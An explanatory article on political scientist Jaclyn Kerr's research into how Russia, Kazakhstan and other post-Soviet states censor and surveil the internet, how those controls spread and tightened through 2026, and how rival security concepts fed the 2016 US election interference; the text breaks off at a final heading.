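# Jaclyn Kerr on digital authoritarianism, information control and AI in strategic stability

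## Kerr's career and the problem the internet poses for authoritarian governments

Jaclyn A. Kerr is a political scientist and former software engineer who studies how undemocratic governments control the internet and how digital technology changes conflict between states. Kerr teaches at National Defense University in Washington, which educates officers and officials for the US military. In most of this work, Kerr asks how a government that depends on managing what its people hear and say stays in power once those people are online. Kerr asked this first about domestic politics in Russia and its neighbors, and later about relations between rival powers.

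Digital authoritarianism is the use of digital technology by undemocratic governments to watch, censor and influence people. A hybrid regime is an undemocratic government that bases part of its legitimacy on elections, courts and declared rights. Strategic stability, which matters in Kerr's later work, is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or escalate, especially with nuclear weapons.

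Kerr earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and Slavic languages and literatures at Stanford in 2002 and a master's in Russian and Eurasian studies there in 2004. According to the curriculum vitae at Brookings, Kerr then worked as an engineer at the security-software company Symantec (2004–2005) and at a subsidiary of the cable company Comcast (2006–2007). Kerr received a doctorate in government from Georgetown University in 2016, then spent three years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and a year advising the State Department on technology policy, before joining National Defense University in 2020. According to NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, Kerr became a professor at the university in 2025. Most of these employers are part of the US government, and Kerr's publications from these years carry disclaimers that the views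 are the author's own and do not state US policy.

### The digital dilemma

An open internet brings an authoritarian government investment and growth, and some public credit for both. It also helps citizens organize against the government. The digital dilemma is the trade-off between these benefits and the threat to the government's rule.

An earlier version of the idea is Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma" of 1968, in which a monarch who grants rights may end up abdicating and one who refuses them may lose both his throne and his life. Around 2010 several writers applied it to the web and made opposite forecasts. Some expected censorship to fail because it cost too much. Others concluded from Singapore and China that a government could have both growth and control. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, a paper for a Stanford seminar, Kerr (2014) inferred from this disagreement that governments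 must differ in the costs and risks they face, so the useful question was which governments face which ones.

The internet poses a risk to authoritarian governments because it spreads news faster and lets activists reach an audience without state television. People who thought they were alone in a grievance also discover how many others share it. But restricting the internet can stunt the technology sector, deter foreign investors, and damage the government's reputation abroad and its support at home. The economic damage depends partly on the country's size. Foreign companies rarely leave a market as large as China's, and a big country can build its own platforms and may even profit from keeping foreign ones out.

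Closed authoritarian governments had the easier decision because they already controlled the press and public association and had little democratic reputation to lose. An open web would have been the one place where people could say what newspapers could not print, a gap that Kerr calls an online-offline "asymmetry." This gap grew more dangerous to these governments as more people came online, so they filtered early, as the equipment became affordable.

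Hybrid regimes held back from building a visible national firewall because they had more to lose. They hold elections and claim to respect rights, and they usually prefer quiet pressure to open force. A firewall would have contradicted that claim at home and abroad. Yet they were also more exposed to what people said online. In *The Russian Model of Internet Control and Its Significance*, Kerr (2018) points out that when a government claims a democratic mandate, critics can use a rigged count or a corrupt official to challenge it. Many hybrid regimes settled for methods they could deny or present as ordinary law. Their supporters flooded opposition websites with junk traffic around elections, so that the sites appeared to have broken down. Governments required some websites to register as mass media, which subjected them to heavier regulation, and sympathetic bloggers crowded out hostile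 ones.

The mass protests of Iran's Green Movement in 2009, the Arab Spring and Russia in 2011–2012 then made a hypothetical danger visible. Governments that had thought of the internet mainly as a source of growth began to treat it as a question of survival. In Russia, Dmitry Medvedev toured Silicon Valley as president in 2010, but by 2014 Vladimir Putin was calling the internet a "CIA project." Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, notes that affordable censorship and surveillance systems also came onto the world market during the 2010s, while democracies disagreed over what internet freedom required, so governments risked less by ignoring it.

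Kerr has grown more guarded about the model over time. The 2014 paper builds on it, but by 2018 she was calling it a "useful fiction" because real policy comes from many agencies that work with poor information and often copy one another. The 2023 article repeats the warning but defends the model for countries where outsiders cannot see how decisions are made. Another difficulty is that nobody observes the costs and risks a ruler perceives, so an analyst can always infer after a crackdown that the fear must have outweighed the cost. The model is therefore useful only if it predicts which governments will restrict the internet, and when.

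### What the doctoral research found

In the 2014 paper, written while she was a doctoral candidate, Kerr starts with six domestic influences on internet policy and narrows them to the three she expects to matter most: whether the regime is closed or hybrid, how many people are online, and how much recent protest the country has seen. She predicts that closed regimes with many users and recent protests will restrict the internet most. She expects hybrid regimes with many users to favor deniable methods and to use blunt ones only if protest frightens them enough.

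Kerr compared Freedom House's civil liberties scores for 73 countries with ratings of internet filtering from the OpenNet Initiative, an academic project that tested which sites governments blocked. Repression offline explained about 30 percent of the variation in filtering. Almost every government that filtered heavily was also repressive offline, but many repressive governments hardly filtered at all.

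The relationship between internet use and online filtering differed with countries' level of political freedom. Among the 30 countries that Freedom House rated "not free," a rise of 50 percentage points in the share of people online was associated with about 1.4 more points of filtering on a five-step scale. Among the 20 "free" countries, the same rise was associated with about 0.8 fewer points. The 23 "partly free" countries, the nearest match to hybrid regimes, showed no significant trend.

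These figures support the claim that regime type affects the outcome but does not determine it. They are weaker evidence about the dilemma itself. Kerr notes that the economic cost of restriction and the technical ability to restrict probably rise with the share of people online, so that one number reflects the threat, the cost of responding to it and the ability to respond. The ratings also record only filtering and blocking, and so miss the deniable methods that hybrid regimes are supposed to prefer. A hybrid regime with a low score may have tolerated open internet use or restricted it in ways the ratings don't record.

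Kerr left protest out of the statistical analysis because no suitable record of protests and filtering over time existed, and relied on cases instead. Uzbekistan blocked more sites after troops shot hundreds of protesters in Andijan in 2005. Belarus tightened its rules after protests in 2006 and again in 2011, and Russia created its first national blacklist of websites in 2012. Restriction followed protest in each case, as Kerr argues, but Kerr chose cases in which it did. They therefore do not show how often protests lead to no new controls, or how often governments add controls without any protest.

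Kerr's dissertation, *Authoritarian Management of (Cyber-) Society* (2016), examined the same relationship between internet regulation and new protest movements, and Kerr did field research for it in Moscow in 2013–2014. *Information, Security, and Authoritarian Stability* (Kerr 2018), a later journal article on the former Soviet states, repeats the dissertation's finding that governments in the region often adopted tighter policies in the months or year after a major protest movement in their own country.

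Internet policy also influences protest. In a 2013 working paper for the University of Strathclyde, Kerr asked why growing internet use had coincided with powerful protest movements in some authoritarian states but not others, and argued that government internet policy was a major factor. If policy and protest influence each other, comparing restrictions before and after a protest cannot by itself measure either effect.

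### How controls spread among former Soviet states

Both versions of the argument treat each government as deciding alone. The filtering data suggested that they might not, because neighboring states filtered to similar degrees. At the same level of offline repression, former Soviet states filtered less than states in East Asia or the Middle East. Kerr did not make much of this pattern because the comparison included only nine former Soviet countries. The 2018 journal article explores it by tracing particular policies instead.

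The article is about policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one state to others through copying, learning, pressure or coordination. The clearest case is SORM, Russia's system for intercepting communications. It requires internet providers to pay for monitoring equipment on their networks and run a cable from it to the security service. Kerr counts at least nine other former Soviet states that copied some part of the legal, technical or institutional arrangement. Outside the Baltics, only Armenia and Georgia did not. The language of "information security," which treats both hostile ideas and hacking as threats to the state, also spread, entering Belarusian law in 2001 and a Ukrainian presidential doctrine in 2009.

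SORM spread across the region largely because its countries had inherited Soviet security agencies. When the Soviet Union broke up, many of the KGB's branches in the republics became the security agencies of new countries, and they often kept following Moscow's lead. The KGB's Russian successor, the FSB, had only a tenth of the KGB's research budget, so engineers left for private firms and kept their old contacts. Russian companies then supplied SORM equipment around the region. Low prices also helped them. A committee of Kyrgyzstan's parliament compared suppliers and found the Russian devices much cheaper than those of Verint, a company with offices in Israel.

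Regional organizations worked more openly. The Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led military alliance, announced in December 2010 that it had found 2,000 problem websites and would shut them down. In 2009, the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, then Russia, China and four Central Asian states, signed an agreement on information security.

There is little evidence for a third possible channel, a common media market. The Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc, discussed a "single information space," and in 2015 the head of a Russian state media company told journalists in Kyrgyzstan that countries sometimes "simply disappear." Kerr names no law that resulted from this pressure.

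### The example of Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan shows how these influences mix. Kerr held a fellowship at the US embassy there in 2012 and that November published a research brief on the internet's role in Kazakh politics. Rakhmetov (2023) finds that the authorities used various censorship tools from at least the early 2000s, when under 1 percent of the population was online. That fits poorly with the idea that the government waited for the internet to become dangerous before restricting it, though Kerr had allowed that hybrid regimes with few users might restrict early because hardly anyone would notice.

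Kazakhstan's security agency, the KNB, is a successor to the KGB and runs a system based on SORM. The legal model came from Russia, but some of the most advanced equipment came from NICE Systems and Verint, which worked through Israeli offices and helped build the KNB's monitoring center under direct contracts with the agency.

At a summit in Kazakhstan in June 2011, the country's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, asked the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation to consider a joint cyber police force and to write "electronic borders" into international law. In August, the leaders of the Collective Security Treaty Organization met in Astana, the Kazakh capital, and agreed to protect one another from anything resembling the Arab Spring.

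In December 2011 the authorities violently put down a long strike by oil workers in Zhanaozen, a town in western Kazakhstan, and news of it got out through videos and blogs. The government cut local internet and mobile networks and detained bloggers. It also sent friendlier bloggers on tours to give its version of events, and later prosecuted online outlets that had reported the story. Rakhmetov treats Zhanaozen as one of the main triggers for systematic censorship.

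Blocking was only part of the government's response. Anceschi (2015), in *The Persistence of Media Control under Consolidated Authoritarianism*, describes how it cut off the supply of political analysis on Kazakh websites while steering users toward other content. Kerr classed Kazakhstan among the more restrictive hybrid regimes, which in her theory filter lightly to protect their reputations. If Kazakhstan was instead a consolidated authoritarian state, as in Anceschi's title, its light filtering needs another explanation.

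In January 2022, Kazakhstan's government abandoned its restraint. It shut off internet access for several days during a violent crackdown on protests that had begun peacefully over fuel prices, as Zhandayeva and Rosenberg recount in *Kazakhstan's Bloody January*. Kerr had predicted in the 2014 paper that large protests could push such governments into using blunter methods.

### Copying or separate reactions?

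Neighboring governments with similar institutions may adopt similar policies in response to similar protests, even without copying each other. Moscow and Minsk both saw protests in 2011, and *Internet Regulation and Political Activism in Post-Soviet Countries* (Benediktov, 2016) records a series of new internet laws in both countries afterward. Each government had its own reason to act, so the timing alone cannot show that one followed the other.

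Kerr finds copying most evident when several states adopt a specific innovation after it first appears elsewhere and a researcher can trace the influence between them, which is a stricter standard than resemblance. SORM meets that standard fairly well. Russia passed the underlying law in 1995, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the other states cannot simply have inherited it. Belarus adopted a law on "operative investigative activities" in 1999, its president ordered SORM into use in 2010, and the state telecom company installed it in 2012, with much of the equipment coming from a Russian firm. Protest alone might have led Belarus to want more surveillance, but it would not have led the country to this legal formula and this supplier.

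The case is weaker for trolls, temporary outages and vague laws on extremism. These are cheap and fairly obvious, so several governments could have thought of them independently.

Formal alliances also explain less than their summit declarations suggest. Armenia belonged to the CSTO but did not adopt SORM, while Ukraine, which was outside the alliance, built one of the region's more sophisticated versions. The older ties between security services, and the companies that grew out of them, fit the pattern of adoption better than treaty membership does. Weber's wider survey, *The worldwide web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*, similarly finds that these controls spread more readily to hybrid and authoritarian states, particularly those with ties to China or Russia. However, the states with such ties may share other traits that would have led them to the same policies.

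The order of events in Kazakhstan partly separates the effect of domestic protest from that of ties to Moscow. The two summits came months before Zhanaozen, so that uprising cannot explain the government's enthusiasm for "electronic borders," though shared alarm at the Arab Spring can. The arrests and prosecutions came after Zhanaozen and can be explained without a foreign model. This evidence suggests that domestic protest better explains when a government tightened control, while ties to Moscow better explain the laws and machinery it used. Measuring either effect would require the kind of data Kerr called for in 2014, with yearly records from many countries of protests, restrictions and relations with other states.

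## How Russia controls its internet, and what the war in Ukraine changed

Russia was slow to censor the Runet, the Russian part of the internet. In December 1999 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, met bloggers and the heads of internet providers, rejected a plan for more central control and promised to consult them before changing policy. In September 2000, a month after hostile coverage of the sinking of the submarine Kursk, he signed an Information Security Doctrine that endorsed free speech but listed flows of information among the threats to national security. For the next decade the government left the web largely uncensored.

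Russia changed its approach to controlling the internet after the protests of 2011–2012. Kerr described the resulting controls in the 2018 Livermore report, which she revised as "The Russian Model of Digital Control and Its Significance," a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019), by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues. She argues that Russia learned to shape what people read and said online without censoring most of it.

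### The parts of the model

Russia's internet controls began with surveillance through SORM, an interception system that dates from 1995 and that the security services extended to internet traffic in 1998. A decree of August 2014 made social media platforms install the equipment too, and a new version announced that year, SORM-3, was meant to store all communications and track individual users' traffic. American University's account of Russian cyber policy lists seven agencies besides the FSB that have gained access, including customs and military intelligence. The system gives the state evidence against people it wants to prosecute, but Kerr notes that outsiders can't tell how much of the data anyone uses. Encryption also limits the system's usefulness, because officers can do little with messages they can't read.

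The second part is a set of vague laws that the authorities enforce against a few people. According to Kerr, officials used the 2012 website blacklist sparingly, blocking selected examples from each banned category. A 2014 law required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register with the state and check their facts as newspapers must. Another law let officials immediately block sites accused of inciting extremism or riots, and they used it against leading opposition outlets during the annexation of Crimea. Few people were punished under such laws, but anyone outspoken could be, and platforms that were liable for their users' posts had reason to delete more than the state asked. These laws work only on people and companies within the state's reach.

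Some details in Kerr's account need correcting. Both the 2018 report and the later chapter date the ban on "propaganda" about same-sex relationships to 2014, but Putin signed it in June 2013. The report also places the demand for access to encrypted messages in a 2014 antiterrorism package, but it belongs to the Yarovaya amendments of 2016, where the chapter puts it. Kolomychenko (2026), in *Who Is Responsible for the Demise of the Russian Internet?*, also dates the Yarovaya law to 2016. That law also makes telecom companies store the content of communications and share it with the FSB. The chapter introduces another error by stating that the law on extremism and riots required a court order, when its purpose was to let prosecutors block a site without one. These errors don't undermine Kerr's argument, and the earlier date for the propaganda law places it closer to the protests that she thinks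 prompted it.

The state also put pressure on owners, though less visibly. Pavel Durov founded VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, and by his account refused to hand over user data or block pages about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anticorruption campaign and the conflict in Ukraine. In April 2014 he lost his job as chief executive, had to sell his shares and left the country. Oligarchs close to the Kremlin came to own most of the company. The state gained a compliant network, but Durov kept Telegram, the encrypted messaging app he had launched in 2013, out of the state's control. When Telegram refused to surrender its encryption keys in 2018, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered it blocked. The attempt knocked out many unrelated sites, but Telegram kept working.

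The government could draw on youth groups such as Nashi, independent hackers and hired networks of infected computers for disruption it could deny, such as the junk traffic that crashed opposition sites around elections. The owners of a crashed site had nobody to sue. But such attacks are temporary, and the denial convinces fewer people each time.

Kerr gives most weight to the mass production of content. Paid commenters, automated accounts and friendly bloggers could promote an official story, or put out so many rival stories that readers gave up on finding the true one, as happened after the downing of the airliner MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. They also filled political hashtags with harmless entertainment and fed different material to groups that already distrusted each other. Kerr expected AI to make this work more precise and more convincing. She concedes that some of these operations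 work better than others. Her evidence is mostly about the techniques and does not measure how many people changed their minds or stayed home from a protest.

### How attention divided a protest movement

Kerr's most developed example is how the Russian authorities weakened the 2011–2012 protest movement without censorship. The protesters had little in common except anger at corruption and a rigged election. In 2012 the authorities jailed members of Pussy Riot, a feminist punk band, for a protest inside a Moscow cathedral, and then stepped up pressure on LGBT groups. Both moves drew attention to the less traditional values of a small part of the movement. Western governments and campaigners responded with outrage, which reached Russians and magnified the effect. To many Russians, a movement about fair elections now looked like one about feminism and gay rights. People who had marched over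 economic and political rights had less reason to identify with it, and the groups within it had less to unite them.

By comparison, Kerr writes, moderate demonstrations in Moscow for peace with Ukraine and for media freedom, which could have appealed to a wider public, received little such coordinated media attention.

The example depends on the government's intent, which Kerr infers. She writes that the two moves "seemed calculated" to have this effect but cites no order or internal document. A government courting religious and conservative voters might have done the same things without thinking about the coalition. The movement was also weakening for other reasons. Putin had won the presidential election in March 2012, and prosecutors charged participants in a May march that turned violent. Kerr describes a plausible way to split a coalition, but the case does not establish how much of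 the split the two moves caused.

### China's firewall, and whether Russia could have built one

Russia tried to frighten people out of posting and to drown out those who posted anyway. In China, by contrast, the Great Firewall filters traffic where Chinese networks connect to the outside world, and companies censor what users post inside it. In his chapter of the book by Ahmed and colleagues, Valentin Weber cites a finding that Weibo, the Chinese equivalent of Twitter, removed 30 percent of contentious posts within half an hour and 90 percent within a day. ByteDance employed 6,000 censors.

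Kerr thought the Russian approach easier to copy because a government needs less money, equipment and administrative skill to prosecute a few bloggers than to inspect everyone's traffic. It also suited hybrid regimes, and former Soviet states already had the groundwork for it. Polyakova and Meserole (2019) also call the Russian model cheaper and easier to transfer to most countries. But Weber notes that China's large home market has produced surveillance companies that outcompete Russia's abroad. Chinese firms have been updating aging SORM equipment in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, so a government can copy Russia's laws while buying Chinese equipment.

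One objection to Kerr is that Russia controlled its internet lightly because it was unable to control it more tightly. Atlantic Council research describes the Runet as a collection of networks, unlike China's centrally built system. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Combats Internet Freedom* argues that China installed its controls in the 1990s, when it could still create chokepoints, and that Russia could not add a complete firewall of that kind afterward. The failed Telegram block fits this explanation well, since the state plainly wanted to censor the app and could not.

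Kerr grants much of this point. She warns that the model "should not be reified," meaning it should not be mistaken for a finished plan. It grew out of experiments, and she writes that it sometimes seemed to result as much from rival tendencies inside the government, or from failed attempts at stronger censorship, as from any wish to look democratic. But the two explanations lead to different expectations. If Russia lacked only the means to censor heavily, it should have done so as soon as it acquired them. If it also thought heavy censorship would do it more harm than good, it should have waited until something changed that judgment. Russia began to acquire the means after 2019.

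### The sovereign internet law

The "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019. Officials presented it as a way to keep the Runet running if foreigners cut it off. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) describes how the law changed blocking in practice. Previously, Roskomnadzor published a list of banned sites, and each internet provider had to block them itself. The law made providers install state-supplied equipment known as TSPU, the Russian abbreviation for "technical means for countering threats." This equipment uses deep packet inspection, which examines the data passing through a provider's network to identify the site, app or type of connection. Roskomnadzor can use it to block, slow or reroute traffic across the country without the providers' involvement. It can also block sites that appear on no public list, and users may see only a message that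 the connection has timed out.

Providers that fail to install the equipment can be fined up to 5 million rubles (about $62,500), and repeated violations can lead to up to three years in prison. In August 2023 the head of Roskomnadzor said that TSPU covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border links.

The state also reshaped the networks to make them easier to control. In 2024 it raised the license fee for providers from 7,500 rubles to 1 million, which drove out small firms. Seven companies now manage more than half of Russia's internet addresses. Since 2021 providers have also had to use a national domain name system, a state-run directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address. The state can use it to send users to a different page or stop a site from loading.

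Fully isolating the country's internet has been harder. Russia has held at least seven disconnection drills since December 2019. Officials called the July 2023 drill a success, but Scientific American's *Russia Is Trying to Leave the Internet and Build Its Own* describes a test that seemingly failed and caused outages.

In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used the new TSPU equipment to slow Twitter, the first time it acknowledged using the system for censorship. So a year before the invasion of Ukraine, it could already make a large foreign platform hard to use. Yet Twitter, Facebook and Instagram stayed available until the war, and YouTube worked normally for two years after it began. Incomplete equipment may explain some of the delay, but it doesn't explain why Russia blocked the first three within three weeks of the invasion. That timing fits better with a government that had been weighing the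 consequences of blocking them.

### The invasion and the threat of disconnection

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Roskomnadzor blocked Twitter and Facebook on March 4 and announced a block on Instagram a week later. A new law threatened journalists who reported independently on the war with up to 15 years in prison. CEPA, a Washington research institute, counts more than 150 journalists who had to flee. Human Rights Watch cites measurements that found at least 418 news sites blocked after the invasion.

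Pressure to close the Runet also came from outside Russia. Major companies that carry internet traffic between countries announced plans to stop serving Russia or faced demands to do so. Ukraine called for a "digital blockade", arguing that Russia used the internet for propaganda and cyberattacks. It asked ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, to remove ".ru" from the global directory, which would have made Russian sites unreachable by name for most of the world. ICANN refused, as Jammot (2022) reported in *The Battle to Keep Russia's Internet Free*.

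In *Runet's Critical Juncture*, a 2022 *SAIS Review* article, Kerr points out that a blockade by Western companies and governments, meant to punish the Kremlin, would have helped it reach its most repressive and technically hardest goal, which was to cut the domestic internet off from the world in a crisis. Russians were then downloading virtual private networks, or VPNs, in record numbers. These tools get around blocks by routing a user's traffic through a server abroad, so they need a working connection to the outside world. Kerr notes that a coalition of internet rights groups condemned the invasion in an open letter to the Biden administration but asked it not to disconnect ordinary Russians. The Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov, who had spent years exposing Russian censorship, had a similar fear, according to The Star's *War censorship exposes Putin's leaky Internet controls* (2022).

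Russia became less connected to the global internet, though the Council on Foreign Relations observes that it did not leave. The Internet Society reports that the number of foreign networks exchanging traffic with Russian ones had fallen from 3,333 to 2,329 by July 2022.

One smaller withdrawal had the kind of effect Kerr feared. After sanctions, some foreign companies stopped issuing Russian sites the digital certificates that websites need to prove they are genuine and to encrypt connections, so Russia's digital ministry began issuing its own. A government that controls certificates may be able to read traffic that users believe is private. In 2015, Kazakhstan introduced a certificate that allowed this. Most of what followed in Russia was Moscow's own doing, though, and would probably have happened whatever Western companies did.

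### The Runet in 2025 and 2026

From July 2024 the authorities slowed YouTube, which had more than 95 million monthly users in Russia, until it was barely usable. From August they blocked messaging services including Signal, Viber and Discord. By April 2026 they had blocked both WhatsApp and Telegram completely. Roskomnadzor also targets tools for getting around blocks. It had blocked at least 197 VPN services by October 2024, and TSPU can recognize and stop several common types of VPN connection.

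Shutdowns were once local but have become routine. In January 2024 the authorities disrupted messaging apps in Bashkortostan, a region in the Urals, around the trial of an environmental activist. In May 2025 users in more than 30 regions lost service around Victory Day, and officials cited the threat of Ukrainian drones. In March 2026 the FSB had mobile internet in Moscow turned off for nearly three weeks. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider with an interest in the subject. One man in the Vologda region told Pedler that he had resorted to renaming his Wi-Fi network to get messages to his mother.

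The state has also begun to use "whitelists", which block every site except those on an approved list. Experts told Human Rights Watch in 2025 that software used in TSPU could do this, but that the authorities had not yet used the function. A year later, Kolomychenko lists whitelists among the FSB's regular methods. Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) describes approved sites that carried banned material and advertisements for VPNs. Whitelists can also let through unapproved sites, because sites with the same hosting company often share an address. The Digital Development Ministry has told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate blocks of addresses, a plan the FSB has endorsed, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026).

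Russians who lose foreign apps are supposed to move to Max, a state-backed messenger from VK, the company that now owns Durov's old network. In July 2026, mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for the data Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). The European Union sanctioned Max's company and VK that month, alleging that the app is full of surveillance tools, according to CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» попал под санкции «за шпионаж»* (2026). VK denies that Max can be used to track people.

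The campaign has moved many users, though perhaps not permanently. By June 2026, WhatsApp's Russian audience had fallen 43 percent and Telegram's 49 percent, according to Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026). By October, WhatsApp's audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since the blocks began, CNews reported in *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). VPNs are a likely reason. Russians downloaded the five most popular ones from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynet. An interior designer in the story turns on a VPN to use WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket, and keeps Max on a second phone because she doesn't trust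 the app.

These controls have harmed Russia in ways the digital dilemma predicts. They have disrupted banking, transport and online shopping. Putin's approval rating in a state-run poll fell from 75.1 percent in February 2026 to 65.6 percent in April, though prices, taxes and weariness with the war probably contributed. Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia's "Sovereign Internet" Campaign* (2026) argues that keeping infrastructure inside Russia has also left the Runet exposed to attack from the air.

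Kolomychenko attributes the government's willingness to accept the damage to a change in who oversees the Runet. Until mid-2025 the FSB's technical departments were in charge and tried not to paralyze the industry. Oversight then passed to the FSB's Second Service, which hunts political enemies and had failed to prevent the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall that killed 151 people. The digital ministry has argued for less destructive methods. Kolomychenko's account of how Putin approved the transfer is partly conjecture, but the rivalry she describes supports Kerr's warning against treating a government as a single calculating ruler.

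### How much of the 2018 model survives

The surveillance has survived and expanded. According to Freedom House, laws from 2023 and 2024 give the state location data from taxi services and internet providers. Russia has also continued to mass-produce content. Carnegie Endowment's *Bots Without Borders* (2026) describes a propaganda system made of replaceable parts, so damage to Russia's digital infrastructure has not weakened its influence.

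Russia still uses prosecution largely to make examples of people. Freedom House cites 935 criminal cases by May 2024 under laws against discrediting the army or spreading false information about it. In a country of more than 140 million people, that is far too few to punish everyone who criticizes the war, but it is enough to frighten the population. The authorities no longer block websites selectively, however, and have blocked more than 236,000 online sources for alleged "fakes" about the war alone.

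The government was slower to give up deniability. When YouTube slowed down in 2024, officials blamed Google's equipment, much as earlier officials had let people believe that opposition sites crashed because of technical failures. By December, Roskomnadzor was citing "disrespect towards Russia" as grounds for action. In 2026, Putin's spokesman said the restrictions would last "as long as necessary."

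Russia's internet no longer feels mostly open, which was what made its model of control distinctive in 2018. ISDP's *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* argues that no country with a previously free internet has tried to wall itself off so aggressively. Kerr had asked whether Russia would eventually converge with China. Russia now forbids largely the same things, but it relies on shutdowns and improvised whitelists, whereas China built its controls in from the start.

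Kerr's broader theory is consistent with this change. It links restraint to hybrid regimes, and a government that jails people for calling the invasion a war has little democratic reputation left to protect. But the crackdown is part of the evidence that Russia stopped being a hybrid regime, so it is not an independent test of the theory. A better test would be a hybrid regime that has acquired equipment like TSPU and still holds competitive elections.

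## How rival ideas of security in cyberspace can cause escalation

Governments that fear online speech at home often suspect that a foreign power is behind it. Kerr argues that this suspicion helped lead Russia to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election. She thinks American strategists were unprepared because their idea of conflict in cyberspace didn't include speech. She makes the case in "Concept Misalignment and Cyberspace Instability," a chapter in *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), edited by Chesney, Shires and Smeets.

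Kerr uses the term "domain concept misalignment" for cases where rival states hold overlapping but different ideas of what counts as conflict in cyberspace. "Domain" is the US military's word for an environment in which it fights, such as land, sea or air. As a result of the misalignment, one state can do something it considers ordinary diplomacy and its rival can take it for an attack.

### Two ideas of security

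After the Cold War, the US government treated the internet as two separate subjects. Its diplomats promoted a global network for free expression. In a January 2010 speech in Washington, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton described internet freedom as a human right, accused authoritarian governments of lowering an "information curtain," and promised to support tools for getting around censorship.

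The Pentagon focused on cybersecurity, which means protecting computers, networks and data regardless of the opinions they carry. It first described cyberspace as a domain in 2004, created Cyber Command in 2010 and issued its first strategy for operating in cyberspace in 2011. Planners most feared a "cyber Pearl Harbor," a surprise attack on power grids or other critical infrastructure. In a 2015 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged better preparation against surprise cyberattacks but did not mention online propaganda or psychological operations.

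Russia's concept of information security, by contrast, also includes protection against hostile ideas. *No Water's Edge* (Wilde and Sherman, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment paper, quotes the doctrine that Putin signed in 2000. The doctrine defined information security as the protection of Russia's "national interests in the information sphere" and named seven external sources of threat. These included other countries' efforts to dominate the world's "information space" and push Russia out of its own information market, as well as foreign planning for information war. Russia's military doctrine of the same year listed "information-psychological" operations beside technical ones as a main external threat.

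Russia also took this idea to the United Nations. In 1998 it submitted the first of many draft resolutions on information technology and international security, which led in 2004 to the first UN group of government experts on the subject. Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an "International Code of Conduct for Information Security" in 2011, and submitted a new draft in 2015 with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. In May 2015 Russia and China signed an agreement that Kerr calls an "Information Security Non-Aggression Pact."

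The United States and its allies objected that these proposals treated media and online content as possible weapons. A government that felt threatened by free debate could then cite international rules to justify censoring it. The objection was reasonable, since both main sponsors censored the internet at home. But the proposals also showed what the Russian government feared, and Kerr thinks American cyber defense planners paid too little attention to those fears.

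### From fear of protest to the 2016 election

Kerr describes what followed as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. It began with US government support for independent media and civic groups in the region since the 1990s, which Washington did not regard as military action. Popular uprisings brought down several governments in Russia's neighborhood in the 2000s, and the Arab Spring and protests in Russia followed in 2011–2012. Russian strategists saw in these events a deliberate American method for overthrowing governments by manipulating information. Kerr writes that the United States had mounted no such military campaign, and that its cyber strategists either did not know of the Russian view or did not take it seriously.

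The Russian government responded by learning to influence online debate at home, and some of its methods, such as paid commenters, also worked abroad. It used them first in neighboring countries and later against the United States.

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a company of paid commenters in St. Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Emails hacked from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, also appeared online. Slides from the National Academies (2017) divide information operations into propaganda, posts meant only to disorient people, and leaks of embarrassing secrets. The 2016 operations relied heavily on propaganda and leaks. They surprised the United States, which was so confident in its technical lead that its strategists had an abbreviation, NOBUS, for things that "nobody but us" could do.

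Kerr calls such a step "diagonal escalation," an action that falls within one state's idea of the domain but outside its rival's. Russian strategists who believed that the United States was already manipulating their society saw interference in an American election as a reply in kind, while Americans saw it as an unprovoked attack on civilian life. Such an attack surprises its target, which did not know it had given offense and did not think of the reply as a form of conflict. Kerr considers this dangerous because a government that believes it has done nothing wrong is likely to hit back hard.

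After the election, many American analysts read a 2013 speech by Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, as a plan for the attack. Kerr points out that Gerasimov presented it as an attempt to understand and respond to American methods.

A smaller operation from October 2016 shows how closely fear of revolt at home could be tied to operations abroad. Lin (2018), in *Developing Responses to Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Influence Operations*, recounts how hackers stole emails from David Satter, a journalist and longtime critic of Russia. Someone then published a selection of the emails with added false passages suggesting that Russian anticorruption campaigners were taking foreign money. Russian state media presented the emails as proof of a CIA plot to start a revolution in Russia. Although the emails were stolen from a foreign journalist, the story was useful mainly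 against the Russian opposition.

According to Kerr, diplomats and regional specialists in the US government knew about Russia's complaints, but they worked in different offices from the people who wrote cyber strategy. Universities and foundations had the same division, with separate research centers and grants for cybersecurity and internet freedom. As a result, Kerr writes, nobody gave enough thought to the question "what if they take this stuff seriously?"

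### The American response and Kerr's alternative

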